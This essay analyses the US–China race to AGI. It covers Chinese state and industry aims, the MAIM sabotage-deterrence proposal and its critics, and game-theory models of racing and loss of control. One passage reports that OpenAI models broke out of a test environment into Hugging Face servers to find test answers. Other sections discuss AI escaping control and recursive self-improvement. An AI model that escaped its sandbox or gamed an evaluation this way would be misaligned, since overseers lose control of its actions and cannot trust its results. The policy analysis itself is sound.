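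This comparison understates China's effort because it leaves out local governments, state banks, military budgets and private companies such as Alibaba. The state could also hide a large AGI programme inside a bigger chip or defence budget. But such a programme would still need computing power, which the state has mostly tried to share widely.

Since 2022 a national scheme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", has directed data centres towards inland regions with cheap electricity, to serve customers on the coast. Yang wants the government to follow this with a single national computing network. Such a network would let a hospital in Shanghai run its software on spare machines in Guizhou, but it would be much less useful for training a leading model. Training needs many thousands of chips that exchange results constantly, so they normally have to sit close together. A government running a crash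 programme would put its best chips in a few places and give them to one or two teams. The AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this in China by August 2026.

The Chinese state funds scientists who are trying to build AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that leading state-funded institutes were exploring alternatives to large language models, especially "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in an environment and not only from text. The best-known advocate of an alternative is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, to run the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He thinks a system must learn from little data and have its own values and goals, as a child does. In 2023 he urged China's national political advisory body to give AGI the priority that Mao's government gave to nuclear weapons and satellites.

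Zhu's proposal was China's nearest equivalent to the American commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project, and it came more than a year earlier. The state takes AGI seriously enough to name his institute after it, but Zhu had to ask for such high priority, which suggests that AGI did not have it in 2023.

The variety of approaches makes China's progress harder to judge from outside. American analysts who only count chips could miss progress made with a method that needs fewer. So far, though, the Chinese systems closest to the American frontier have been large language models built by companies, and those models depend heavily on chips.

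Yang's essay is a useful guide to how some scientists close to the Party view AI. He writes that AI is neither "digital life" nor a second kind of mind, and that people who think otherwise could lead the country into strategic mistakes. He warns against "large-model worship", the pursuit of ever bigger models for their own sake, and prefers small specialised models that industry can use. Yet he also wants China to concentrate its efforts on breakthroughs in large models and advanced chips. The same policy can include both aims, which is one reason observers disagree about what the policy is.

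### What company leaders want

Chinese companies are much less ambiguous about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He thought it might take two, five or ten years but would come within his lifetime. He added that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal in AI. In September he described AGI as only a starting point and said the final aim was superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in every respect. He described three stages on the way, in which AI would learn from people, then assist them by acting on its own, and finally train its successors.

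In 2026 more of the industry began to discuss the last of these stages, recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". As recently as September, *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026) had found Chinese technology bosses reticent about the danger of runaway AI while their American counterparts were calling for a slowdown. The two observations are compatible, because people can discuss self-improvement as an engineering goal without discussing its dangers.

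jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. They expect machines that can do most human work, but not machines far beyond human ability that could take control. If so, they would see a valuable product where some of their American rivals see a decisive weapon. Wu's 2025 speech is an exception, and since the companies say different things to investors, engineers and officials, a general impression of this kind deserves some caution.

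Like their American counterparts, these executives have an interest in sounding ambitious. Alibaba sells the cloud computing that AI developers need, and Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. But Liang, at least, is probably sincere, because he said AGI was his goal when his hedge fund was financing DeepSeek and he had no outside investors to impress.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

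In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, published an article that, according to jacquesthibs, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals that people never intended and threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

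Readers disagree about the meaning of the journal's phrase *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). *Baofa* can mean a sudden burst or outbreak, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand the phrase as the looser "intelligence burst", which could just be a period of rapid progress. The rest of the warning supports the stronger reading, because ordinary rapid progress alone would not give a machine goals of its own.

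They also disagree about the article's authority. The Central Committee controls *Qiushi*, so its editors are unlikely to print a warning about human survival that the leadership finds unacceptable. The article therefore makes the subject safer for Chinese officials and academics to discuss. But the leadership can tolerate a view without adopting it. jacquesthibs writes that some readers may take the article as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for AI development to slow down.

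Other Chinese writers had already warned about the dangers of AI. In early July, Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, as the news site Guancha (2026) reported. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Zhong Yan (2026), in a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, used the incident to argue that a capable system with a narrow goal could do harm without malice.

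Zhong's July article was more guarded than the journal's November article. It attributed the claim that AI threatens human existence to Elon Musk, while the November article made a similar claim itself. Zhong also cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, who puts the chance that AI escapes human control completely at 10 to 20 per cent, and gave the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk.

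Two weeks after the *Qiushi* article, the People's Daily ran a long piece on AI safety by Zhang Hongshi (2026), the head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang lists loss of control among the risks and recommends close monitoring of high-risk systems, records that auditors can check and a human who can step in. He bases his argument on Xi's speech in July and mentions neither an intelligence explosion nor human survival. This is only weak evidence that the warning had not become the standard line, because Zhang is a regional academic and may have written the piece earlier. A Politburo statement with a similar warning, or binding rules on AI systems that train their successors, would be much stronger evidence of a change in policy.

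The article suggests that some people near the centre of the Party now take seriously the possibility of explosive AI progress, which makes it harder to say that Beijing is uninterested in the idea. But they describe it as a danger to everyone. A government that shared this fear might hurry to build such AI before its rivals do, or it might try to stop anyone from building it, and the article does not show which it would do.

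### Four readings of the evidence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the US–China race to AGI a dangerous fiction. He finds little evidence that China's leaders are seeking lasting dominance through superintelligence, and warns that acting on the story could provoke Beijing into starting such a race. China's plans, its budgets and its lack of pooled computing power all support his view of its leaders' aims.

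It is weaker on what companies might do. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the race argument, the rival can be any actor, so a company racing to AGI would satisfy the premise. If DeepSeek built AGI, the Chinese government could take control of it the same week, regardless of its five-year plan. A sceptic can reply that a company short of chips and without the state's full support is a less frightening rival than a national programme. That is a reason to expect China to be slower, but it doesn't show that nobody there is trying to build AGI.

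Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues instead that Beijing's priorities and the industry's own constraints have pushed Chinese developers to race "along other axes of progress". Price and openness are plausibly two of these axes. Zhou Li (2026), a Chinese commentator, writes that Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu let anyone download their best models (Kimi K3, V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, respectively). He says these models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable American ones, in some cases less than a tenth. Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking in the summer of 2026, according to Zhou, so the companies were competing on quality as well.

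The adoption of AI by ordinary industry is another such contest, and the one that Beijing's plans emphasise most, but it is not clear that China is winning it. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argued in 2024 that the country was better at inventing new technology than at spreading it, citing its slow uptake of earlier digital tools, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. Sui's figures show some progress since then. By 2025, more than 35,000 factories were at the basic level of China's official scale for smart manufacturing, and over 8,200 were at the next level up. But Yang puts the number of Chinese manufacturers in the millions. Even if there were only two million, and each smart factory belonged to a different company, only about 2 per cent of them would have one.

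Jacob Stokes's CNAS report on AGI and the two superpowers uses four lenses to judge whether China is pursuing AGI. It finds that no single lens is enough and that the truth is probably "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and the report says it might never become one. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme, because it leaves room for ambitious companies, curious scientists and a government with other priorities. It is also hard to refute, because almost anything China does next would be consistent with a mix.

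Other analysts believe China is already racing. Hannas and colleagues describe a race towards AGI in which the United States pays too little attention to Chinese alternatives to large models. Jacob Helberg made the same claim in 2024, without evidence. A stronger version of this view is that Beijing is hiding its effort. The Chinese government is secretive about military technology. If it feared that openly pursuing AGI would bring tighter chip controls or sabotage, it would have good reason to talk about factories and global cooperation instead.

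Secrecy could explain a lack of public evidence, but that doesn't show that a secret project exists. Some signs of such a project would be hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in American journals, and guessed correctly that the scientists who had been writing them were working on a bomb. An AGI project would similarly take well-known researchers out of public view. It would also need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity in one place.

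In the summer of 2026, Chinese companies published the weights of their best models, which Americans could download. A state that believed those models would soon give it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to allow this. The practice may not last. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, though DeepSeek still released the weights of V4 Pro in August. Such limits would not necessarily show an interest in AGI, because a government might restrict a model only because it is good at hacking.

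On present evidence, the fourth premise of the race argument holds for some Chinese companies but is unproven for the Chinese state. American officials who rely on it should say whether they mean the companies or the state, because the two call for different policies. A race against companies mainly requires attention to chips, theft and copying, while an American crash programme to match a Chinese one makes sense only if China's government is running such a programme.

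### How Beijing uses the rivalry

Chinese officials and academics also use competition with the other side to justify policies they favour. Chen Boliang and Li Minrong (2026), researchers at a Fujian centre for the study of Xi's thought, argued in the People's Daily that AI increasingly follows the rule of "winner takes all". They reasoned that developers and customers find it hard to leave one country's technology once they settle on it, so a country that falls a step behind may lose the initiative. They took their theme from Xi, who had compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. They warned against stagnating for the sake of stability and against pursuing speed recklessly.

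This is a race argument, but the prize is a position in the world market. It closely resembles David Sacks's case for selling American chips abroad, and depends on neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion. It also leads Chinese writers to a policy of doing without American technology, which Sacks hoped to prevent.

Yang explains the reasoning for self-reliance in the most detail. He writes that China's weakest point is its dependence on others for high-end training chips, and that foreign companies also control the main software for building AI. He sees an opportunity in this because outside pressure often stimulates innovation, and a foreign blockade combined with enormous demand at home could push China to find methods that use less computing power and electricity. He wants Chinese chips and software to be designed to work together, so that each creates a market for the other.

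The policy benefits Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which get customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and state institutes like Yang's and Sui's, which get research money. Much of the burden falls on Chinese AI companies, which have to train on worse chips or wait for better ones. American export controls make the policy easier to defend, since Yang can point to a real blockade. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, so the rivalry strengthened an existing case for self-reliance.

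The security services use American AI in a similar way. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six risks from AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China. The concern is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws quickly can help attackers as well as defenders. But Chen's first risk was that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and threaten China's "political security". Halter concludes that the Party worries most about losing political control. Catherine Thorbecke makes a similar point in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), writing that Beijing's nightmare is people using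 AI to tear society apart before any machine goes rogue. A security minister can cite both the hacking threat and the political one to justify more surveillance and control.

Abroad, China presents itself as favouring cooperation over a race. At the Shanghai conference, Xi said that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. The conference also marked the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which is based in Shanghai. Xinhua calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries build their own AI.

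Zhai Yun (2026), a researcher at the Central Party School, makes the case for such a body in *Guangming Daily*. Zhai argues that advanced chips, computing power, good data and talented people are becoming concentrated in a few countries and large companies. Those countries also write most of the technical standards, so poorer ones supply data and customers but have little say over prices or rules. The complaint is fair, and many governments outside the rich world share it. Zhai does not dwell on China's position as one of the few countries with leading models, or on the influence over standards it would gain from an organisation it founded and hosts.

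In the People's Daily, Meng Fanzhe (2026) uses OpenAI's accident to argue for Chinese technology. Meng recounts that when engineers at Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in, several closed models could not help because their safety guardrails blocked work on the attack code. The engineers finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Meng concludes that open models make everyone safer, and links this to China's new organisation. The example shows that an open model can help defenders in an emergency, but an attacker could download the same model, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

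China's offer to the rest of the world depends on that openness continuing. If regulators restricted foreign access to the best Chinese models, governments that had built services on them would have to accept older versions or look for another supplier. A foreign government would then be making the important decisions about their technology, which is the situation Zhai warns against.

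## The proposal to deter rivals from building superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to stop any state from winning the race to superintelligence, whereas export controls slow a rival and a crash programme would speed up its sponsor. They argue that no great power would stand by while another built superintelligence, and that each would threaten to disable the other's project before it could succeed. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, when neither nuclear power dared attack because the other would destroy it in return.

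Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google. When the paper appeared in March 2025, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and works for the Pentagon. All three accept the second premise of the race argument, that sole possession of the most advanced AI could be decisive, but they conclude that this makes racing dangerous, because rivals will use force rather than let someone else take so large a prize.

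### From a prize to a standoff

The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that built it and lost control of it would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not it goes to plan, and they can't rely on a promise to use the result peacefully.
3. Large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to disable, so rivals can act on that fear.
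4. A government that expects rivals to disable its project has little reason to start one.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, illustrates the second step with Russia, which would not be reassured if the United States said its intentions were peaceful. Even allies would worry, because an AI that escaped human control would threaten them too.

The third step depends on how companies build AI today. Leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself better, but only by using time and money it would otherwise spend on research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats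 of sabotage may be the default, since states could simply sabotage each other if it were easy enough.

Proposals to attack data centres are older than MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites a 2023 article in Time magazine in which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky urged countries to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted this threat to enforce an international ban on frontier AI. In its minimal form, MAIM needs no treaty, because each state would enforce a limit on the others for its own protection.

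### The point of no return

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Research that people do with AI's help does not count. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion and turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, when people would have the least opportunity to check what the systems were building.

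A defender of the paper, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that the danger to a rival comes from the gap between the two states' AI capabilities rather than the level either has reached. If China is six months behind, it may find that tolerable at the present pace. But if a recursion made American progress ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

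Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave a rival time to act. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks the gap might be only days or weeks. They reply that governments could then agree on an earlier threshold, provided they could inspect each other's projects.

Even the later threshold would be hard to police. Claude did about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August 2026, which was not a recursion because people still supervised the work. But a Chinese official would want to know when that share approached 100 per cent, and outsiders know the August figure only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

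### How the threat would work

States would begin with espionage and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks if those failed, and strike data centres only as a last resort. The smaller steps would signal alarm while leaving the rival time to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this ladder of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want governments to discuss which AI projects would be intolerable, and eventually to verify what happens in each other's data centres.

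They also advise states not to fortify their AI projects too heavily, because a project that nobody could stop would look like a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences. This left each country vulnerable to the other's missiles and made a first strike less tempting.

The standoff is meant to be temporary. The best outcome, according to the paper, is a slow recursion that several countries supervise together after agreeing how to share the benefits.

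Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complain that the paper doesn't clearly separate what states will do from what they should do. Its abstract says MAIM describes the existing situation, and elsewhere the paper says it does not advocate attacks. The commenter who defends the paper concedes that this "could have been clearer". The commenter reads the paper as claiming that states can already cripple each other's largest AI projects and should try to preserve that vulnerability as the technology changes.

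### Non-proliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence works only against opponents with something to lose. A terrorist group that wants to make a pathogen has no data centres to threaten, so the second part of the strategy is non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. American export controls have a different aim, to hold back China, but better tracking of chips would help with both.

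The third part, competitiveness, covers what a state may do to get stronger without making a bid for dominance. It includes using AI throughout the economy and the armed forces, and making advanced chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

Non-proliferation is hard to combine with deterrence, because laboratories must be secure enough to keep out criminals but still let a rival's spies see that AI is not recursively improving itself. Both may be possible for now, since a superpower's intelligence service can get past defences that stop ordinary thieves. But as AI helps more people become capable hackers, the security needed to stop criminals might also keep out the spies.

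### The Manhattan Project and the "AI war"

Hendrycks and colleagues think the USCC's proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project would provoke sabotage, because a project big enough to win the race would be too big to hide. If China thought it was losing, it could disable the American project instead of trying to overtake it, and an effort meant to make the United States more secure would have caused a conflict.

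Wang had sounded very different two months earlier. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). In an interview about it, he said that "the number one goal" was leadership, not safety.

The advertisement pointed readers to a letter, published by Scale AI, that mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Wang first asked the government to divide its AI spending as leading technology companies do, with about 60 per cent for computing power, 30 per cent for data and 10 per cent for algorithms. He said algorithms were getting 90 per cent, so the change would have at least tripled the share for data, which Scale sold. He also asked for more energy production, a review of regulations, federal agencies that were ready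 to use AI by 2027, and standards for testing frontier models.

These requests fit the competitiveness part of the later paper. Wang continued the theme in April 2025, when he told a House committee what the United States had to do to stay ahead of China (*Statement by Alexandr Wang*, 2025). But the paper warns that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", so a clear American victory in the AI war could itself bring on sabotage. A country following Wang's advice would need a lead big enough to be worth having but too small to frighten China, and the paper does not specify how big that is.

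Wang gained another stake in the question in June 2025, when Meta struck a deal with Scale that brought him into its effort to build superintelligence. Fortune (2025) wrote that Wang would certainly benefit greatly from the deal, but that it was unclear whether Meta would.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy, compare MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or doubtful.

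| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A missile launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps, none of them obviously the one to stop |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites can detect launches, and other instruments can detect tests | Outsiders can see large data centres but may not know what runs inside them |
| Attribution | The victim can usually tell who attacked | A saboteur can imitate another country |
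| Ability to retaliate | Enough weapons, such as those on submarines, survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an attack that used advanced AI |
| Reliable effect | Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | Developers can rebuild a data centre or move their work elsewhere |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how the other is likely to respond | Governments have not agreed that building AI justifies an attack |

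Hendrycks and Khoja think MAD is the wrong comparison. Under MAD, a state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM it stops the dangerous project directly, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it does not have to admit responsibility, because the project fails either way.

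They are right that sabotage doesn't depend on retaliation, but the saboteur still has to fear retaliation by its victim. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. And if the sabotage is so secret that engineers blame a failed training run on faulty equipment, it delays the project without deterring anyone.

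The threat of sabotage is credible only if the rival believes that AGI could bring domination. Suppose Chinese leaders consider American domination and nuclear war equally disastrous. They think an American recursion has a 30 per cent chance of leading to domination, and that sabotage would halve it. If sabotage carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, it reduces the total danger from 30 per cent to roughly 25, so they go ahead. If the risk of war is 20 per cent, the total rises to about 35, so they hold back. They also hold back at the lower risk of war if they see only a 10 per cent chance of domination to begin with. Someone who shares James Fearon's doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence would therefore have little reason to risk sabotage.

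Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. But a company can automate its research a little more each month without anyone outside noticing, whereas a national blackout is obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be a useless threshold, since states could not tell what it ruled out.

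In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states will find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the MAIM paper assumes. A state with poor information may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would carry this danger, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. Both pieces appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds.

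### The objections from RAND

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of RAND, published the first detailed criticism, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within weeks of the paper's release. They doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state would lose its programme whether it gave it up for fear of sabotage or carried on and was sabotaged. Carrying on offers some chance of success, so a determined government might as well try.

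Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would not have to give up all AI development. They would aim the threat mainly at especially risky methods, such as a recursion, which would push states towards safer ones. A government that still wanted to use the risky methods would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. This answers much of the objection, because a state that gives up only a recursion keeps its data centres and the ordinary benefits of AI. But it does not address the case of a government that believes only a recursion can save it from defeat.

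Michael Mazarr, one of the three, later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's approach might require disabling far fewer targets, because the most advanced training is concentrated in large data centres. Mazarr's objection becomes stronger if developers learn to spread that training across many sites.

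He worries more about panic. Each side would watch the other's AI projects closely for a danger it could not clearly recognise, knowing that waiting too long might be fatal. The three RAND researchers call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the fear comes from superintelligence itself, and that agreed steps of escalation would calm it. They have a point about the source, but a public doctrine of sabotage would also lead each government to expect an attack, and frightened governments might fortify and hide their projects before any inspections existed.

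### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike could not disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that work. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI and avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would protect its data centres, networks and essential services so that no single attack could cripple them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making the American AI industry better able to withstand an attack, which would help discourage one.

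Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable so that no state can make an unstoppable bid for dominance, while Mazarr wants to protect them so that no state is tempted to attack.

The merits of the proposal depend largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects a long series of small advances that come at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country total control. If he is right, preparing to attack would create a new danger. If AI that improves itself can instead produce an overwhelming lead within months, rivals would be unable to stop a country with well-protected data centres. The forecasts of November 2026, which moved the expected date of automated AI research earlier, make such a rapid lead harder to dismiss, but they contain little about how quickly better AI would turn into military power. Mazarr concedes that leaders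 might act on a mistaken belief that a sudden shift was coming.

### Whether any government has adopted the idea

No government has publicly adopted MAIM. Mazarr judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. The White House's stated aim of "global dominance" is also hard to reconcile with MAIM, which is meant to prevent any state from dominating.

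The idea of stopping China by force has moved closer to practical planning. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama White House official, recommended in a Center for a New American Security report that the United States hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. At an online event, he said agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence would justify intervening.

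Press coverage made this sound more like a call to attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported it under a headline about bombing Chinese data centres, and the Chinese portal China.com called the idea "extremely reckless" in a headline. Stokes did include strikes among the options, but he described them as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, in a passage quoted by the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. An exercise could just as easily persuade officials never to order a strike.

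Think tanks already run similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series at RAND in which participants faced an imagined AGI crisis in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. These exercises prepare people to think about such decisions, but they do not commit any government to anything.

Stokes's exercise would also cover only part of MAIM. It concerns what the United States might do to China, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect the United States to accept that China could do the same to it, and to hold back from its own bid for superintelligence. A government that prepared to sabotage its rival while racing ahead itself would be ignoring the restraint that MAIM calls for.

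Governments could be making such plans in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to study a rival's data centres, since that is their job. But a secret plan could only help a state carry out an attack. To deter China from starting a recursion, the United States would have to let Beijing know that it was prepared to stop one.

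## Whether racing to AGI serves a state's own interest

The deterrence proposal relies on threats of sabotage to keep states from racing. Those threats would be unnecessary if racing left states worse off even without sabotage. Several writers argue that it does, even for a selfish state that accepts the race argument's four premises. Whether they are right depends mostly on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI and how much competition raises that likelihood.

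### When racing always pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the view they oppose as a game between two states. Each state decides whether to race, and the numbers represent how well each does.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to race would do little to prevent this outcome, because each side gains by breaking it.

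*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reaches a similar result. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. They are more likely to speed up when being first is worth more than the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the model, exactly one country always develops AGI, so the two cannot agree to leave it unbuilt.

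### Adding a shared loss of control

The table leaves out any disaster that would hit both sides. Suppose losing control of AGI lowers each state's score by 20 points, whichever state built it. The chance of losing control is q if one state races, p if both do and zero if neither does. These figures are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn that only the order of their own numbers matters.

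If B holds back, A now gets 4 − 20q on average by racing, compared with 3 by holding back, so holding back is better for A once q is above 5 per cent. If B races, A gets 2 − 20p by racing and −20q by holding back. B's racing already exposes A to the risk q, so A need only consider how much its own racing would add. Holding back is then better for A only if p exceeds q by more than 10 percentage points.

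| q | p | A races alone | A holds back, B races | Both race | What A should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 | Race, whatever B does |
| 6% | 8% | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.4 | The same as B |
| 6% | 18% | 2.8 | −1.2 | −1.6 | Hold back, whatever B does |

Each state still gets 3 if both hold back. When q is 6 per cent and p is 8 per cent, both racing and both holding back are stable outcomes, because neither state wants to race alone or to hold back alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. An agreement to hold back would not need punishments, but each state would have to be confident that the other was keeping it. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that B will. If q were 10 per cent and p 15 per cent, 50 per cent would be enough. When p is 18 per cent and q is 6 per cent, A should hold back whatever it expects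 B to do.

A forum post from 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a general version of the 5 per cent threshold. It scores a pause by both sides as zero. A state that expects its rival to pause should then pause too if

chance of catastrophe > W / (W + D),

where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. If the two are equally large, the chance must be above 50 per cent. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is.

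The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so fear of a Chinese victory gives the United States no reason to break a pause that China is keeping. That fear does make it more valuable to be certain that China is complying. One reader of the post noted that leaders may not weigh the outcomes as a state would. An elderly official who hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing might place a very high value on getting it soon.

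### How competition could raise the risk

Restraint is the better choice against a racing rival only if two racers are much more dangerous than one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a model of why they might be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
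- µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- s is the level of precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. A team scores 1 for building AI safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of precautions.

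If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ / (e × n), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. A team's own carelessness causes a disaster only if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. With more teams in the race, each has less reason to worry about safety because it is less likely to build the winning system, while cutting precautions still improves its chances.

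The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1. At that value, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in skill.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

More information about rivals' progress raises the risk because a leading state that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. A state with a big lead can be careful, but this does not offset the danger of close races.

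Adding teams to the race can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

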